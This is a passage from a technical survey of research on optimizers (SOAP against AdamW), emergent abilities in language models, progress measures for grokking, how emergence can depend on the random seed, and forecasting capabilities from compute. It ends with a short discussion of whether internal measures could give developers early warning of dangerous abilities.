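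### SOAP: a different way to adjust the weights

Vyas, Morwani, Brandfonbrener, Kakade and others also tried to speed up training itself. Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Its separate step sizes for each weight work badly when the best direction involves several weights at once. Take two weights and the loss

100(w₁ − w₂)² + (w₁ + w₂)²

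The loss is steep when the weights move apart and gentle when they move together. The gradients for w₁ and w₂ are usually of similar size, so Adam gives both weights similar steps. Adam would work better in the coordinates w₁ − w₂ and w₁ + w₂, where it could take small steps in the steep direction and large ones in the gentle direction.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) put this idea into practice in *SOAP*. It builds on Shampoo, an older method that tracks how the gradients in the rows and columns of a weight matrix vary together. They proved that an idealised version of Shampoo is equivalent to running a simpler relative of Adam in rotated coordinates. SOAP therefore rotates each gradient into Shampoo's coordinates, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. Finding the coordinates takes a lot of computation, so SOAP updated them only every 10 steps in the main experiments, while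 it updates Adam's running averages at every step.

On language models with 360 and 660 million weights and batches of 2 million tokens, SOAP needed at least 40% fewer steps than AdamW and 35% less time. With batches of 256,000 tokens, it needed about 25% fewer steps and 15% less time on the smaller model. SOAP therefore helps most with large batches, which let many chips work in parallel. Vyas and colleagues acknowledged that leading language models were about 100 times larger than theirs and that the savings might not carry over.

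Later comparisons found smaller speedups. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many claimed speedups came from comparing a new method with a badly tuned AdamW. They tuned all the methods carefully and measured speed by how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss. SOAP and similar methods were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon, a rival method that needs less memory, did better than SOAP with small amounts of data and worse with large amounts.

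In another benchmark, SOAP did worse than AdamW on the larger models. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two benchmarks mainly to implementation details, and notes that neither benchmark updated SOAP's coordinates at every step. Khona and colleagues found that standard SOAP, which also updates them less often, became unstable with very large batches because its coordinates lagged behind the current gradients. They updated the coordinates at every step and improved how SOAP estimates them. The modified SOAP and Muon both beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion weights, with SOAP slightly ahead of Muon. Their batches contained up to 100 million tokens, so the result doesn't contradict the smaller gains that Wen and colleagues measured with more ordinary batch sizes.

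SOAP's main drawback is how much time and memory it needs per step. In a comparison at 760 million weights, *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that SOAP reached the lowest loss, but used 4.5 times as much optimizer memory as AdamW and took more than twice as long per step. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) found a similar trade-off outside language. SOAP and Muon ended with a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps, but much of that advantage disappeared at equal running time.

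## How has the work changed the study of emergence?

The parity paper gave researchers a reason to study emergence by looking inside the network. The public dispute has mostly been about whether jumps in test scores are real. Barak and colleagues analyzed a case in which the score jumps even though the weights change gradually, and other researchers then looked for the same pattern in grokking and in language models. Kakade and later co-authors added that a jump can depend on a training run's random seed.

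### Real jumps or an effect of scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. For example, on a test of short sums and products, versions of the language model GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better.

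Failures could mislead people too. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings when given only one example, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion weights, beat chance without the design changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of these jumps. When models add two four-digit numbers, the share of perfect answers rises abruptly with scale, but the number of changes needed to correct the answer falls much more smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule. If an underlying score improves smoothly but a test reports only whether it has reached a threshold, the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold.

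Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was close to chance. But they thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because multiple-choice tests also showed them, and because they couldn't use the smoother loss to predict at what scale a jump would come.

Sparse parity is a difficult case for the explanation that sudden jumps come from how performance is scored. The loss is a smooth score, but it also stays flat during the plateau, so measuring it instead of the error doesn't remove the jump.

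Barak took a middle position in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak agreed that smoother metrics remove many sudden improvements, but argued that some remain important because many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require a long series of correct steps.

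For example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that any mistake makes the final answer wrong, so a model that can correct its own errors would do better.

The jump is predictable if the task's steps are known, but Barak argues that people often can't break a task into steps until someone has solved it. In that case, even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not show which tasks the model will solve that one with a tenth of the compute can't.

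The dispute has since narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers also see sharp changes in continuous metrics and in networks' internal states. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real internal change. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) proposes judging an ability by whether a compact internal mechanism explains it, rather than by the shape of its curve. Researchers have not applied that test to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

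### Progress measures for grokking

The parity paper most clearly influenced *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They credit Barak and colleagues with introducing progress measures, and say that their own results likewise show continuous progress rather than a random walk. By their account, Barak and colleagues proved that training would strengthen a certain mechanism and chose a measure to match, while Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained network solved its task and built their measures from that.

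The task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37 instead of 150. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted those examples perfectly but did badly on the others until it had made about 10,000 passes over the data.

The trained network turned addition into rotation:

- It represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation of k × a/113 of a full turn.
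- It combines the rotations for a and b using the standard trigonometric formulas for adding angles.
- It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from all the others. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct one. But the network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

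Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They then defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the network learns the rotation method. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

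| Phase | Passes over the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network had therefore built most of the correct method before its score on new examples improved. The score jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. This plateau differs from the one in sparse parity, where the network trains on fresh examples and has nothing to memorise.

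Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures apply only to this task, and that they couldn't predict when the jump would come. Even so, the idea of progress measures spread through their paper as well as the original parity paper. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to the parity paper, while Barez and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues for their definition.

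### Why networks learn these features

Networks use rotations to solve modular addition, even though other methods also work. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the margin, which is the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, measured on the example where that gap is smallest. Earlier theory had shown that, with a very small penalty on weight size, the best solution has nearly the largest margin possible for its total weight. Morwani and colleagues worked out what such a solution looks like.

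The idea is easiest to see in sparse parity with two hidden switches. Two neurons that square their sums are enough:

(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4 · x₁ · x₂

A weight on any other switch would use up some of the limited total without increasing the margin. Morwani and colleagues proved the general version for k hidden switches and neurons that raise their sums to the k-th power. If there are at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, every active neuron in a maximum-margin network has weights of equal size on the hidden switches and no weight on the rest. Networks trained on 10 switches, 4 of them hidden, came close to this solution.

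For modular addition, they proved that each neuron uses a single frequency, which partly explains the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. The theorem covers a simpler network, whose neurons square the sum of their inputs. It predicts that all 56 frequencies appear when the modulus is 113, whereas the transformer mainly used five. In experiments with ordinary ReLU neurons, each neuron put most, but not all, of its weight on one frequency. The theorem also describes only the final solution, so it can't predict how long a plateau in training will last.

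### From small tasks to language models

Researchers have since found similar early signs in language models. Barez and colleagues describe one study in which attention heads began to track sentence structure before the model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing this tracking delayed the improvement, which suggests that the tracking helped cause it. In another study, the circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was on a plateau.

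*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a further reason why outputs can lag behind. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses a separate set of weights, the readout, to turn that into a score for each possible next word. Training has to improve both steps. Early in training, the model Pythia-1B incorrectly continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the same hidden state was combined with the readout from the end of training, "are" correctly scored higher.

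He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the information appeared in the model's outputs sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The point in training when a model first gives correct answers can therefore reflect when its readout develops. But they trained each small model only once, and they found the information in the hidden states by fitting a simple classifier to a task they had already chosen.

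Most such studies examine a model after training. Predicting a transition in advance is a stronger test, and *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports such a prediction for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The researchers fitted a formula to five Pythia models, fixed its constants, and predicted when induction would appear in six others. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured value, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six models were Pythia variants trained on data without duplicates, so they were fairly similar to the original models. A measurement on OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training data, also agreed closely with the formula.

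*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers more skills. Models with 410 million to 13 billion weights acquired them in a fairly consistent order, even across model families. The researchers could also predict the learning curves of some combined tasks by comparing the models' internal representations of those tasks with their representations of other tasks. They suggest using the order to check whether a model is developing abilities earlier than expected.

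### A jump can be a matter of chance

Most scaling studies train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues, including Kakade, trained many models that differed only in random seed. The runs often split into two clusters, those that learned a given skill and those that didn't.

Suppose failed training runs score 0% and successful ones 90%, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% for four increasingly large models. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 72%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that models can learn the skill only once they reach the third size.

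Zhao and colleagues tested this by training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then evaluating them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs scoring above 20% also rose gradually, except for a sharp increase between two and three layers.

There was also a real threshold in depth, as transformers with one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were. But the cluster of successful runs appeared at a size well below the one at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size could badly overestimate how large a model needs to be.

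All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any digit of the answer, and the runs still formed two groups.

To test existing language models, they took Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mix of news and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mix. With 5% MMLU data, most versions of the model with 500 million weights scored close to 0%. With 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or above. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU, but the training loss formed a single group.

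This is weaker evidence about emergence than the addition results. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the two groups mainly differed in whether they had learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. A model with 1.5 billion weights succeeded consistently at 10%, but it was also trained for five passes over the data instead of two, so its size may not explain the whole difference. No large model was retrained from scratch, because repeated runs would cost too much. Barez and colleagues cite a study of repeated language-model training in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

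The parity work also treated luck as a resource, and Zhao and colleagues cite its argument for wider networks. They conclude that a forecast must include both the chance that a run learns a skill and how well a successful run performs.

### Forecasting from compute

Another approach is to predict test scores directly from compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Hanlin Zhang and Kakade worked with Jin and another Stanford researcher to estimate, from the results of about 7,000 models, the scores attainable with a given amount of training compute. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above the scores of 98% of models at any amount of compute. They then checked whether the curve still held for models released in the following months.

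On four of six tests, the share of later models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. But a flat line that ignored compute was not much worse, with an average error of 3.6 points across all six tests, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

On difficult mathematics problems, the curve kept moving upwards. In a separate fit, the estimated attainable score on these problems for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on a test that relies more on knowledge. The compute or number of weights needed for an ability is therefore not fixed, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new training method could raise the curve again.

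They checked their forecasts only on existing tests and within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. Barak was concerned with what happens beyond that range, on tasks that no model has yet solved. The results show that some scores are predictable, but not whether new abilities are.

### Could progress measures give early warning?

A progress measure might help AI safety by revealing a dangerous ability before a model displays it. If an ability can appear after a little more training, a developer who tests a half-trained model learns little about the finished one. An internal measure that rises earlier would give the developer time to stop the run or change the data.

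The known measures are poorly suited to predicting new abilities because researchers already knew the solution when they found them. Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only after identifying the five frequencies in the finished network. They then calculated it for saved copies from earlier in training. Researchers can't do this for an ability that no model has yet acquired, because they have no finished network to examine.

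The parity measure avoids part of this problem because anyone can calculate how far the weights have moved without knowing the hidden switches. But it only shows that the network is learning something, which is informative when there is one thing to learn and much less so in a language model learning many things at once.

A more practical use would be to study an ability in small models and predict when larger ones will acquire it, as *The Kinetics of Training* did for induction. This requires the ability to appear in small models first and to work in much the same way in larger ones. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, and that the signs need prospective testing before anyone relies on them. They also outline a system that would monitor a training run, intervene when a measure crosses a set limit, and check the result, but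 nobody has published one that does all of this at scale.

The collaborators have made only modest claims about safety in this work. In their paper on margins, Morwani, Edelman, Oncescu, Zhao and Kakade wrote that understanding the inner workings of neural networks could make them safer and more reliable to use. Barak's 2023 post is about prediction and doesn't discuss safety, but its argument implies that a developer could forecast a model's loss accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.
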